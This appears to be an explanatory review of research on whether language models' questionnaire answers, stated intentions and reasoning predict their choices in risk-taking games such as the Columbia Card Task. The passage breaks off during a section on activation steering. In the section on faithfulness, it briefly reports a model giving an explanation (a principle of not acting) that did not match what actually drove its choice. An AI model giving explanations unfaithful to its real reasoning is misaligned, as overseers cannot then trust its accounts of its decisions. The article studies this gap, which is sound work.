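# Do language models' stated reasoning and risk attitudes predict their choices in games?

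## What a model says, what it chooses, and how the two are compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned in training. People now use these models to make decisions as well as to hold conversations. Models play poker, choose between lotteries, bargain with each other and act as governments in simulated crises. They can also generate statements about their own behavior, such as ratings of how cautious they are, explanations of their strategy and announcements of their next move. A growing body of research measures how well these statements predict the models' choices.

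A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own traits, attitudes or intentions. Much of the interest in self-reports is practical, because they take very little effort to collect, while a behavioural test can run to a hundred exchanges or more. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that using self-reports in place of the test assumes that one disposition lies behind both what the model says and what it does. Psychologists tried the same shortcut on people long ago, with mixed results.

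The Columbia Card Task is a game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a text version of it to 11 models. In each round, the model is told how many points a good card earns, how many of the 32 cards in the deck are loss cards, and how large the penalty is. It then chooses how many cards to flip. Flipping even one loss card erases the round's winnings and also subtracts the penalty. In one sample round, a good card earns 15 points, the penalty is 75 points, and the deck contains two loss cards.

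Suppose a model gives its highest rating to the statement "I see myself as someone who is cautious", and then answers "12" when asked how many cards to flip. The chance that *k* flipped cards include no loss card is (32 − *k*)(31 − *k*)/992, and the average payoff peaks at about 34 points, with seven cards. Flipping three cards wins 45 points with a probability of 82% and averages 23 points a round. Flipping twelve wins 180 points with a probability of 38%, loses 75 otherwise, and also averages about 23. Choosing twelve cards over three therefore means accepting much wider swings for about the same average payoff, which is hard to reconcile with caution. But nobody told the model how many cards a cautious player flips, and twelve might still seem careful compared with twenty.

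### Five kinds of statement

The rating in this example is a *general self-description*, and its weakness is its breadth. A trait such as caution summarises behaviour across driving, money, health and conversation, so a model that is cautious overall could still play a particular hand of cards in many ways. A model may also have learned in training which answers to a personality questionnaire look good. Early results are poor. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) examined the statistically reliable links between models' self-rated traits and their behaviour, and found that only 52% ran in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%.

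An *intention for a named task* is much narrower. In the card-game study, one item read "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", with the game and the number of rounds spelled out. Here the problem is more likely to be time and memory. The model states its intention before it has seen any rounds, and "loss-averse" doesn't specify a number of cards. If the game takes place in a new session (a session is one conversation, within which the model can see everything said earlier), the model has no record of its intention. Keeping both in one session preserves the record but makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that can read its earlier answer may simply choose to match it.

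A *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before it gives its decision, covers the details of the actual round, such as 15 points, two loss cards and a penalty of 75. The main worry is therefore less that the trace is vague than that it might not reflect what determines the choice. Traces also tend to contain arguments for different options, so an observer who has read a good case for four cards and a good case for nine still has to guess which the model will choose.

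The *stated conclusion* is the decision a model names at the end of its reasoning, before it is carried out, such as "I will flip seven." It leaves little to guess about what the model will choose, but the resulting action can still differ. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the number in the answer field may not match the number in the sentence above it, and the software that reads the answer can pick up the wrong number.

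An *announcement* is a non-binding statement to other players about what one will do, so it requires a game with an opponent. The opponent's presence can also give a player reasons to break it. A player may promise restraint in order to profit when the opponent relaxes, or may make a sincere promise and then change course because the opponent did something unexpected.

### Risk aversion as a number

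Economists prefer to quantify caution. A player is risk averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. Take a 50-50 gamble between 40 and 160, which averages 100. Suppose the player's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that going from 40 to 80 feels as good as going from 80 to 160. The gamble's average satisfaction is then ½ ln 40 + ½ ln 160 = ln 80. This player would accept a sure 80 instead of the gamble, giving up 20 points of average payoff to avoid the risk.

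The logarithm is one member of a family that economists call constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility:

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} & \gamma\neq 1\\[2ex] \ln x & \gamma=1\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is a positive amount and γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. At γ = 0 the player cares only about the average and values the gamble at 100. The value falls to 90 at γ = 0.5, to 80 at γ = 1 and to 64 at γ = 2. A negative γ describes a player who seeks risk, and at γ = −1 the same gamble is worth about 117. "Constant relative" means that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number multiplies the gamble's value by that number. For example, a player with γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) values a gamble between 400 and 1,600 at 800.

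This provides an exact standard for checking a model's stated risk attitude, meaning what it says about its willingness to accept uncertain outcomes. But the formula accepts only positive amounts and the card game has losses, so somebody has to decide how many points the player has before the round begins. The same logarithmic player should flip two cards in the sample round if it starts with 100 points and six if it starts with 1,000. The prompts of Kocielnik and colleagues mention no starting score, so even a perfectly consistent player could describe its attitude accurately and an observer still couldn't predict how many cards it would flip.

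### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Predictive agreement and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A statement has predictive agreement if it helps an observer predict the model's choice better than base rates alone would, and it is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the choice. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes much the same distinction and uses "simulatability" for how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

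A model's stated reasoning can agree with its choices without being faithful to what caused them. Suppose a model flips three cards in every round because it favours small numbers whenever a prompt calls for an integer, but each time it writes that it has weighed the odds and would rather be safe. An observer who believes this will correctly predict few cards every time, even though the odds had no effect on the choice. The explanation would be exposed as false only if someone made the deck nearly harmless and the model still flipped three.

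Faithfulness can also hold without agreement. Being unpredictable is often an advantage in poker, so a good player may follow a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose a model reports that it bluffs half the time in a certain spot, and this is exactly how it decides. The report is completely faithful, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will bluff the next time it is in that spot.

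Some researchers nevertheless use prediction to test faithfulness, and they have a decent argument for it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation reveals the model's criteria for deciding, and that knowing these criteria should make it easier to predict the model's answers on similar cases. They asked 18 models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a second case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in at most two features. They made each prediction once without the original model's explanation and once with it. Across 7,000 such pairs, the explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

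But in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

None of this work involved a game, but the design is easy to adapt. An observer could see one hand with the model's explanation, then predict what the model would do with a slightly different hand. It is less clear how far success in such a test shows that the explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that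 other models lack. But the model that always flips three cards could pass the test if the second hand happened to look like the first. To find out whether reasoning drives a choice, an experimenter has to alter the reasoning and see whether the choice changes.

### One decision, many decisions, many models

If a poker player bluffs half the time, we can predict roughly how often it will bluff over a thousand hands, but not whether it will bluff on the next one. So it matters a great deal whether a study compares a model's statement with a single choice or with how often the model makes that choice over many hands.

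The strictest comparison checks a statement against a single decision, such as whether a model flips seven cards after stating that it will. This works well for stated conclusions and announcements, which name an action, but badly for statements about probability. For example, one fold is consistent with a stated 70% chance of raising.

The natural comparison for such statements is the action distribution, which is how often the model picks each available action over many repetitions of a situation. If the model said it would raise 70% of the time and raised in 70 hands out of 100, the statement was accurate, no matter which hands it raised. For the current hand, the statement gives an observer only the odds of a raise.

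Ranking the models is a looser comparison still. The researcher collects self-reports from several models and checks whether the ones that sound most cautious also flip the fewest cards. The ranking can be perfect even when every self-report is badly wrong, as when three models say they will flip two, four and six cards and then flip ten, fifteen and twenty. The order may be enough for somebody choosing which model to buy, but not for somebody who wants to know what one particular model will do tomorrow.

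The same data can make a questionnaire look useless or informative, depending on whether the comparison is between runs of one model or between different models. In the card game, Kocielnik and colleagues found no relation between a model's self-rated neuroticism and its card-flipping from one run to another, but models with higher neuroticism ratings flipped fewer cards than other models. The study included only eleven models and examined several traits, so the pattern across models might not replicate.

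### Matches that base rates produce

Suppose a model says "raise" before 80% of its poker hands and raises in 80% of them, but what it says is statistically independent of what it does. Its statement and action will both be "raise" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of hands, and both will be something else in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, counting everything other than a raise as one alternative. The two therefore agree in 68% of hands by chance, so a report that a model "does what it says two-thirds of the time" may not show that its statements predict its actions.

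The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It takes the observed agreement *p*ₒ, subtracts the agreement *p*ₑ that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the example, 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0, and 84% gives (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If a model's stated answer and its actual move are each "raise" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11. Match rates can hardly be compared between games, or between models with different habits, without this correction for chance.

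Kappa can be positive even when a model's statements don't improve an observer's best guess about its choices. If the model in the earlier example, which says "raise" in 80% of hands and raises in 80%, does what it says in 75% of hands, kappa is 0.22. An observer who always guesses "raise" is right in 80% of hands, while one who relies on the model's statements is right in only 75%. The statements still carry information, because the model raises 84% of the time after saying it will and 62.5% of the time after saying it won't. But "raise" is the best guess in both cases. Whether this counts as predictive agreement depends on whether the observer wants to guess the action or estimate its probability.

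The choice of baseline therefore matters. Mayne and colleagues use a score with the same form as kappa, but replace chance agreement with the accuracy their predictors reached after seeing the model's answer to the original case but not the explanation. This is a more demanding comparison, because an observer who has seen one past choice already knows a good deal. On this scale, the explanations produced between 11% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. The score becomes noisy when the baseline is high, because little improvement is possible.

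### How well people's words predict their choices

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Most of the human evidence comes as correlations, which run from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one (or to −1 when the relation runs in reverse). Correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20, according to Kocielnik and colleagues, who cite Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and a later review by James Hemphill. With a correlation of 0.20, and assuming bell-shaped data, the person who scores higher on the trait in a randomly chosen pair will also show more of the behaviour about 56 times in 100.

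Intentions predict behaviour better. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 tests of a theory that traces behaviour to intention, and intention to attitude, social pressure and a sense of control. In the 48 tests that allowed the comparison, intention correlated with later behaviour at 0.47. At that correlation, if two people are picked at random, the one with the stronger intention will also score higher on the behaviour about 66 times in 100. Statements worded "I intend to" and "I will" predicted behaviour somewhat better than "I want to".

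The figure of 0.47 is probably a bit high as a benchmark for models, because in most of the studies people reported their own behaviour afterwards, so one self-report was predicting another. Armitage and Conner found that intention and perceived control together had a correlation of 0.55 with self-reported behaviour and 0.44 with behaviour that was observed or taken from records. They also describe a tax evasion study by Hessing, Elffers and Weigel, in which people's attitudes correlated with what they said about their taxes but not with official documents. Researchers record a model's moves directly, so 0.44 is the closer comparison.

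People's descriptions of their own risk-taking barely predict how they behave in tasks designed to measure it, and their behaviour in one task barely predicts their behaviour in another. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested 1,507 adults using 39 measures of risk-taking, including the Columbia Card Task. The average correlation was 0.06 between questionnaire measures and behavioural tasks, 0.08 among the tasks, and 0.20 among the questionnaire measures.

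"How willing are you to take risks?" and "How many cards?" probably measure different things, and noise in the tasks seems to explain only a small part of their weak correlation. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?*, a commentary on these data, stresses that the tasks give less repeatable results than the questionnaires and track real risky behaviour less closely. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used far more data, from 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They put reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for questionnaires about risk attitudes and 0.25 for tasks. Even if both instruments measured exactly the same thing, those reliabilities would limit their correlation to about 0.39. But the correlations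 they found between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower, and differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

A model whose questionnaire answers don't predict how many cards it flips is doing about as badly as people do, so that result alone is weak evidence of anything peculiar to machines. A model that states an intention for a specific task and then ignores it does fall short of how well people follow their intentions. Stated conclusions should match choices much more closely than questionnaire answers or intentions do in people, since someone who says "seven cards" and a moment later flips twelve would puzzle any experimenter.

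The human correlations describe differences between people, showing whether those who intend more also do more. Many of the correlations for models come from repeated runs of a single model under slightly different settings, and show whether that model flips fewer cards in runs where it sounds more careful. Kocielnik and colleagues treat their within-model correlations as directly comparable with the human figure of 0.47. That seems premature, because the closest human equivalent would follow one person through dozens of questionnaires and games, and the 0.47 doesn't come from studies of that kind.

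## Risk questionnaires set against risk-taking tasks

The most direct way to test whether a model describes its own caution accurately is to give it a questionnaire, then a gamble, and see whether its answers match its choices. Two overlapping teams, Han and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues, did this with the Columbia Card Task. How to interpret their results depends on what the number of cards a model turns over measures.

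### What a card count measures

Psychologists use a hot and a cold version of the task, both described in *Event‐related potentials in response to feedback following risk‐taking*. In the hot version, people turn over cards one at a time and see each result, until they stop or hit a loss card. In the cold version, they say at the start of each round how many cards they want to turn over, and they learn their score only after the whole task. The models play the cold version, which is better for measurement because a loss card in the hot version ends the round and hides how many more cards the player wanted.

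The text version has different stakes from the human one. *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking* gives a sample round in which a person turned over ten win cards worth 30 points each and then a loss card that subtracted 750, for a score of 300 − 750 = −450. Under the rules that Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models, the loss card would also have erased the 300 points. But their penalties are smaller relative to the gains. A loss card subtracts as many points as 2.5 to 10 win cards add, compared with 8 to 75 in the human version. Because of these differences, it makes little sense to compare the raw card counts of people and models.

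Up to a point, each extra card makes the payoff vary more, because it raises both the possible win and the chance of losing. The average number of cards can therefore serve as a measure of risk-taking, and *Paediatric population neuroimaging and the Generation R Study* uses it this way for children aged 9 to 11. In the sample round from the previous section, which has two loss cards, the standard deviation of the payoff (its spread) is 46 points with three cards, 88 with seven and 124 with twelve. It peaks at 135 with sixteen cards. Beyond that, extra cards mostly make a loss more likely, and a player who flips 31 of the 32 cards is sure to lose, so a very high count looks more like a miscalculation than a taste for risk.

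Kocielnik and colleagues used decks with one, two or three loss cards, gains of 10, 15 or 20 points and penalties of 50, 75 or 100. A player who cares only about the average payoff should flip 11 to 15 cards when the deck has one loss card, 4 to 9 when it has two, and at most 6 when it has three. The average over all 27 combinations is about eight cards, so a risk-averse player should average fewer.

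### Personality scores and card play

Han and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 12 instruction-following models, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements and scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Self-Regulation Questionnaire covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models also played the card game and took tests of stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, which here means dropping one's own answer to agree with the user. Each model completed the full set 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three temperatures (settings for how random the choice of words is).

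About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, which is more than chance would produce, so the self-reports carried some information. But only about half of those links ran in the same direction as in humans. Qwen3 235B was an exception, with 82% of all its links in the human direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, but those figures were too uncertain to rule out chance.

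Questionnaire scores predicted behavior in the card game less well. Psychologists expect more risk-taking from people who are open and extraverted, and less from people who are conscientious, agreeable and self-regulated. Across the 12 models, none of these five links was significant, and only the one for agreeableness was in the expected direction. The only clear result for any group of models was in the Qwen family, where models with higher self-regulation scores took fewer cards.

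The prompt may partly explain this result. It gave the models the goal to "maximize total points" and asked for only a single number. A player with that goal should choose the number with the best average payoff, regardless of its attitude to risk, so the prompt left little room for differences in risk attitude to affect the choice. The later prompt by Kocielnik and colleagues omits the goal.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' dispositions with a persona, a short description of a character for the model to play. One read, "You are a character who is disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented." People with these qualities tend to take fewer risks. The researchers then tested whether they could tell from a model's answers that it had received the persona. They could tell from the questionnaire, where self-regulation scores rose and conscientiousness scores rose even more, but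 not from the card game, with any of three phrasings of the persona. However, the persona never mentions risk, and a disciplined player whose goal is to score points might reasonably flip as many cards as before.

### Intentions stated for the game itself

Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, so Kocielnik and colleagues compared them with statements based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which name a particular action, setting and time. The model rated four kinds of statement from 1 to 7: that a strategy is sensible or worthwhile (attitude), that others expect it (norm), that the model could stick to it (control), and that the model will stick to it (intention). The strategy was "a loss-averse strategy" for the card game in half the runs and "a gain-seeking strategy" in the other half.

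The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers again varied the system prompt and temperature, and also varied the seed, a number that fixes the random draws. This gave 27 settings for each strategy and so about 54 observations per model. They scored each game by how closely it followed the named strategy, so the correlation shows whether a model followed a strategy more closely in the runs where it had endorsed that strategy more strongly. It doesn't directly show whether the model flipped fewer cards when it sounded more cautious.

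When models completed the questionnaire and the task in the same session, the pooled correlation over all four tasks was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.28). Without the implicit-bias task, in which a model sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups, it was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The correlation on the implicit-bias task was −0.59, so stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped sorting. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that people sometimes show the same reversal, and that the theory covers only behaviour under deliberate control. That is a decent reason to report the task separately, but excluding the only task with a negative correlation necessarily raises the average.

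The card game's result is far below the 0.40 average. Much of that average comes from honesty, which here means how well a model's stated confidence holds up on factual questions.

| Task (kind of statement) | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
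| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

In a random pair of runs of the same model, the run with the stronger stated intention also follows the card-game strategy more closely about 57% of the time when the model states its intention and plays in the same session, and about 54% of the time when it does these in separate sessions.

The models also differed widely around the pooled correlation of 0.22. In the same session, the correlation was 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.53 for Qwen3 235B, 0.50 for Mistral Large and 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other seven models fell between −0.21 and 0.17. So a few models followed their stated intentions in the card game fairly well, but most didn't noticeably follow them.

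Two details make the card-game correlation look more convincing than its size suggests. First, in the other tasks, the observations form two clusters, one for each strategy, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between them. Only in the card game did play also vary smoothly with the ratings within each strategy. Second, the correlation held up when Kocielnik and colleagues removed any general habit of giving high or low ratings. For each setting, they subtracted the rating for one strategy from the rating for the other, did the same with the number of cards flipped, and correlated the differences. The card-game correlation rose to 0.46, while the one for sycophancy vanished. However, they pooled all 11 models, so the 0.46 may partly reflect that some models are more suggestible than others, in both their ratings and their play.

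### Priming or a common cause

A model's stated intentions could agree with its play for two reasons. One is priming, in which the model's earlier answers are still in context when it chooses and influence the choice. The other is a common cause, in which something the model learned in training shapes both its ratings and its play, so they agree even when neither can affect the other. A questionnaire is useful for predicting what a model will do elsewhere only if there is a common cause, because a model in use has seldom just answered a questionnaire about its task.

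Separate sessions help to distinguish priming from a common cause, because the model then plays without seeing its questionnaire answers. Sycophancy is the clear case of priming. Models that had just rated statements about independent judgement almost never gave in to the user, while models that had rated statements about deferring gave in 43% of the time. When the questionnaire was not in view, models gave in 55% of the time and the correlation disappeared. The honesty correlation mostly remained, which fits a common cause better.

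This test is inconclusive for the card game. The drop from 0.22 to 0.12 is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.06 to 0.26, includes both no drop and a drop to zero. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the change as a "marginal reduction" in one place and as a collapse in another, and both descriptions are consistent with the data.

With no questionnaire in the session, the models flipped 8.9 cards on average. After rating statements about a loss-averse strategy they flipped 8.1, and after rating statements about a gain-seeking strategy they flipped 18.9, though nobody had asked them to adopt either strategy. A player who flipped that many cards in the two-loss-card round above would lose about 18 points a round on average.

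The figure for the loss-averse strategy is odd in its own way. An average of 8.1 is almost exactly what a player who ignores risk should flip, assuming the rounds were spread evenly over the 27 combinations. So even right after rating statements about loss aversion, the models as a group weren't playing more cautiously than the best average payoff requires. (This doesn't mean that they worked out the odds. A model that flipped eight cards in every round would have much the same average.)

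Answering the Big Five questionnaire also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, although it never mentions cards, strategies or risk. The models averaged 13.2 cards after it, instead of 8.9. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering the questions makes trait-related content more prominent, which then influences later choices. But the 44 ratings could also have affected the choice because they are a long run of numbers just before a request for another number, and the study did not include neutral text of the same length for comparison.

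Two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across sessions when the researchers pooled all four tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.38 to 0.66. Llama's correlation has little to do with risk, since in the same session its intentions correlated at −0.07 with its card play and at 0.87 with its honesty. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell the most, from 0.72 to −0.14, although its traits had matched the human pattern best in the study by Han and colleagues.

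### Personas made the answers steadier

Changing the temperature or seed doesn't give a model a different character, so Kocielnik and colleagues ran everything again with 30 personas in place of the settings. The personas included a former Olympic discus thrower, an organiser of paranormal events and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. If the models had lacked agreement only because they lacked a stable identity, using the same persona in both sessions should have restored agreement.

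The personas made the self-reports steadier. Across the four tasks, the correlation between a model's intention ratings in two matched sessions rose from 0.53 to 0.67. For openness, it rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the correlation between intentions and card play in separate sessions stayed at 0.10. None of the nine models that lacked agreement across sessions gained it, and in the two that had it, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B.

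Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that personas can change how models describe themselves without changing how they behave. That conclusion seems too broad for risk-taking, because they picked the 30 persona descriptions to overlap as little as possible in wording, and a description such as "discus thrower" doesn't imply any particular number of cards in the risk-taking task.

A persona that mentions risk has a large effect on the model's choices. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B personas that stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The model then chose among nine locations for finding food. Locations with higher numbers gave larger rewards, but a predator attacked there more often, which the model had to learn from experience. In the second half of the solo rounds, the average location number was 3.1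 with a risk-averse persona, 4.5 with a neutral one and 7.2 with a risk-seeking one, compared with 4.3 for the model without a persona. The predator caught the risk-averse agents in 15% of rounds and the risk-seeking ones in 58%.

The gaps are partly due to selection, because Okada and colleagues tried eight personas and kept three that were well separated. A persona that intends to avoid risk is also close to an instruction to avoid it, so the result shows mainly that the model follows such descriptions, not that its own account of itself would have predicted its choices. Still, the result rules out the idea that persona prompts change only what models say. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the neuroscientist Dean Mobbs of Caltech is an author of all three studies.

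### How much was there to predict?

Two measures can correlate only if both vary. Taller people tend to weigh more, but if you measured one adult's height and weight on 27 mornings, the two would barely correlate because the adult's height would stay almost the same. A new seed, or a line such as "Respond to instructions", is about as unlikely to change a model's attitude to risk. A low correlation across such settings could mean that the model's stated attitudes are unrelated to its choices, or just that its attitude to risk never changed.

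For the Big Five, the second reading is hard to dismiss. When a model answered the questionnaire twice under the same settings, its two neuroticism scores correlated at 0.10 and its two openness scores at 0.01. The differences between runs were almost entirely noise, which can't predict how many cards a model flips. Kocielnik and colleagues defend the questionnaire by showing that, at least with personas, a model's answers to the statements for each trait agree with one another about as well as people's do. This shows that each set of answers is internally consistent, but not that a model was really more neurotic in one run than in another.

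The personas gave openness scores some real variation, and the same-session correlation between openness and card-flipping rose from 0.06 to 0.21. With the same personas, the correlation for intention was 0.13. The rise for openness was significant in one analysis but not in another, and priming could account for it. Still, for risk-taking at least, the advantage of specific intentions over broad traits looks less secure than it does in the headline comparison.

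Intention ratings have more to work with in the main experiment, because the named strategy changes between runs. Even so, the self-reports for the card game were not very repeatable. They correlated at 0.23 between matched sessions, which Kocielnik and colleagues count among their "high" values, and card play correlated at 0.41. As with the human questionnaires and tasks, this limits the correlation that one could expect, here to

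$$\sqrt{0.23\times 0.41}\approx 0.31$$

The 0.12 from separate sessions is about two-fifths of this ceiling. The ceiling is rough because the questionnaire was in view during play in only one of the two sessions, so 0.41 probably understates how repeatable the play is. If play were perfectly repeatable, the ceiling would be 0.48 and the 0.12 would be a quarter of it. There may be a modest link between stated and actual risk-taking that a better questionnaire would detect, but these data give no sign of a strong one.

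The questionnaire may also have recorded an imagined person's attitude to risk instead of the model's own. The prompts for both the questionnaire and the game told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural study and must not mention being an AI. It may have imagined one participant when answering the questionnaire and a different one when playing the game.

### Ranking models against each other

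In the separate-session runs with personas, differences between models accounted for about 80% of the variation in card-flipping, so the natural test is to compare models. There is some evidence that models differ consistently across tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a simulated drone, sort hospital patients by urgency and invest money. In each task, a model rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose among five options from cautious to bold, which let the researchers compare how boldly the models acted at the same level of perceived danger. Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks.

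The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues treat it as an isolated exception, but one model in six is a large share, and with Grok 4 included, the drone ranking agreed only weakly with the others (a rank correlation of 0.33). The tasks also share a format, which may make the models look more consistent than they would be across unrelated kinds of risk. But if even part of this consistency is real, a questionnaire could predict some of the differences between models.

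It is much less certain that any questionnaire predicts risk-taking. Across models, neuroticism was strongly linked to taking fewer cards, with a standardised slope of 0.63, but this was one of eight pairings of a trait with a task, and the only other significant pairing ran against the predicted direction. The prediction for neuroticism was also recent. Only a year earlier, Han and colleagues had listed the link between neuroticism and risk-taking in humans as unclear. The card counts also came from sessions that already contained the questionnaire, which had raised the number of cards taken.

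The intention ratings can't show whether stated risk attitudes predict risk-taking. Across models, those that stated stronger intentions followed the named strategy more closely, with a slope of 0.24. But each model rated both strategies, so its average rating measures how willing it is to follow whichever strategy is named. A model with a high average could still be either timid or reckless when it isn't given a strategy. In separate sessions, the slope for the control statements is exactly 0.00, probably because the same game is scored once as loss-averse play and once as gain-seeking play, and the two scores would cancel.

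With eleven models, a correlation must exceed 0.60 to be significant, compared with about 0.40 for 25 models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested 25 models from 17 developers, using a questionnaire written for language models, with phrases such as "I tend to" in place of "I feel". To measure behaviour, people rated the models' responses to 20 ordinary user requests. The study also found a gap between self-report and behaviour, so neither the small sample nor the borrowed human questionnaires can fully explain the gap, although this study didn't involve gambling.

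*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares the questionnaire profiles of eight models with profiles based on how likely the models were to generate various responses. The two kinds of profile diverged, and for most traits and values the direction of the error changed from model to model. Rankings of the models might therefore be wrong, because errors that differ this much can change the models' order, whereas shared errors can leave it intact.

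When a task is as simple as the card game, someone choosing between models can skip the questionnaire and test them on the task itself. The whole experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues took about 103,000 model calls and cost around $200. A questionnaire would be more useful for behaviour that is expensive or dangerous to test, but its ranking of models would then have to hold across tasks that nobody has run.

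Researchers can also compare only a limited number of models, and many of these come from the same few families. They can instead alter one model's internals to produce as many variants as they want, as Kocielnik and colleagues did in a follow-up published four months later.

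## Changing a model's internal state and measuring both self-report and choice

Whether a model's questionnaire answers agree with its choices doesn't show whether the two have a common cause. A model that rates itself as cautious and flips few cards might have a single internal setting for caution, or two unrelated habits, one of describing itself as careful and one of answering with small numbers. Someone who sees only the prompts and the answers can't tell these cases apart.

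In their October 2026 follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues give three possible explanations for the gap between self-report and behaviour. A model may compute the two from different internal representations (patterns of internal activity), so that changing one leaves the other unchanged. Or it may have a single representation of its attitude to risk, but use separate processes to convert it into a rating and a number of cards. Or the gap may be an artefact of how researchers ask the questions, because a questionnaire item and a card game may never put the model in comparable internal states.

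A questionnaire and a task could disagree just because each picks up a different habit of answering. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives good reason to suspect this. Many personality questionnaires mix statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both. Such habits accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between 56 models on a personality questionnaire, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Gambling tasks had the same problem, because a model may favour whichever option carries a particular label.

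Kocielnik and colleagues avoided some of these problems by making the same change to a model's internal state while it answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it chose how much risk to take. If a single attitude underlies both its answers and its choices, changing that attitude should change both.

### How activation steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each fragment of text, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction or steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the trained model.

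The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means, a recipe that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls simple and well supported. A researcher runs the model on prompts that urge risk and on prompts that urge caution, averages the activations for each kind, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{risky}}-\bar h_{\text{cautious}},\qquad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\sigma\,\hat v$$

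Here *h* is the activations at one layer, and v̂ is the direction scaled to length one. σ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the dose. Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (2, 5, 1) after risky prompts and (2, 1, 4) after cautious ones. The difference is (0, 4, −3), which has length 5, so v̂ is (0, 0.8, −0.6). If σ is 2, a dose of 1 adds (0, 1.6, −1.2) to *h*.

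Kocielnik and colleagues added each direction at eight or nine layers in the middle of the model, once with a dose of +1 and once with −1. The swing is the difference between the two scores.

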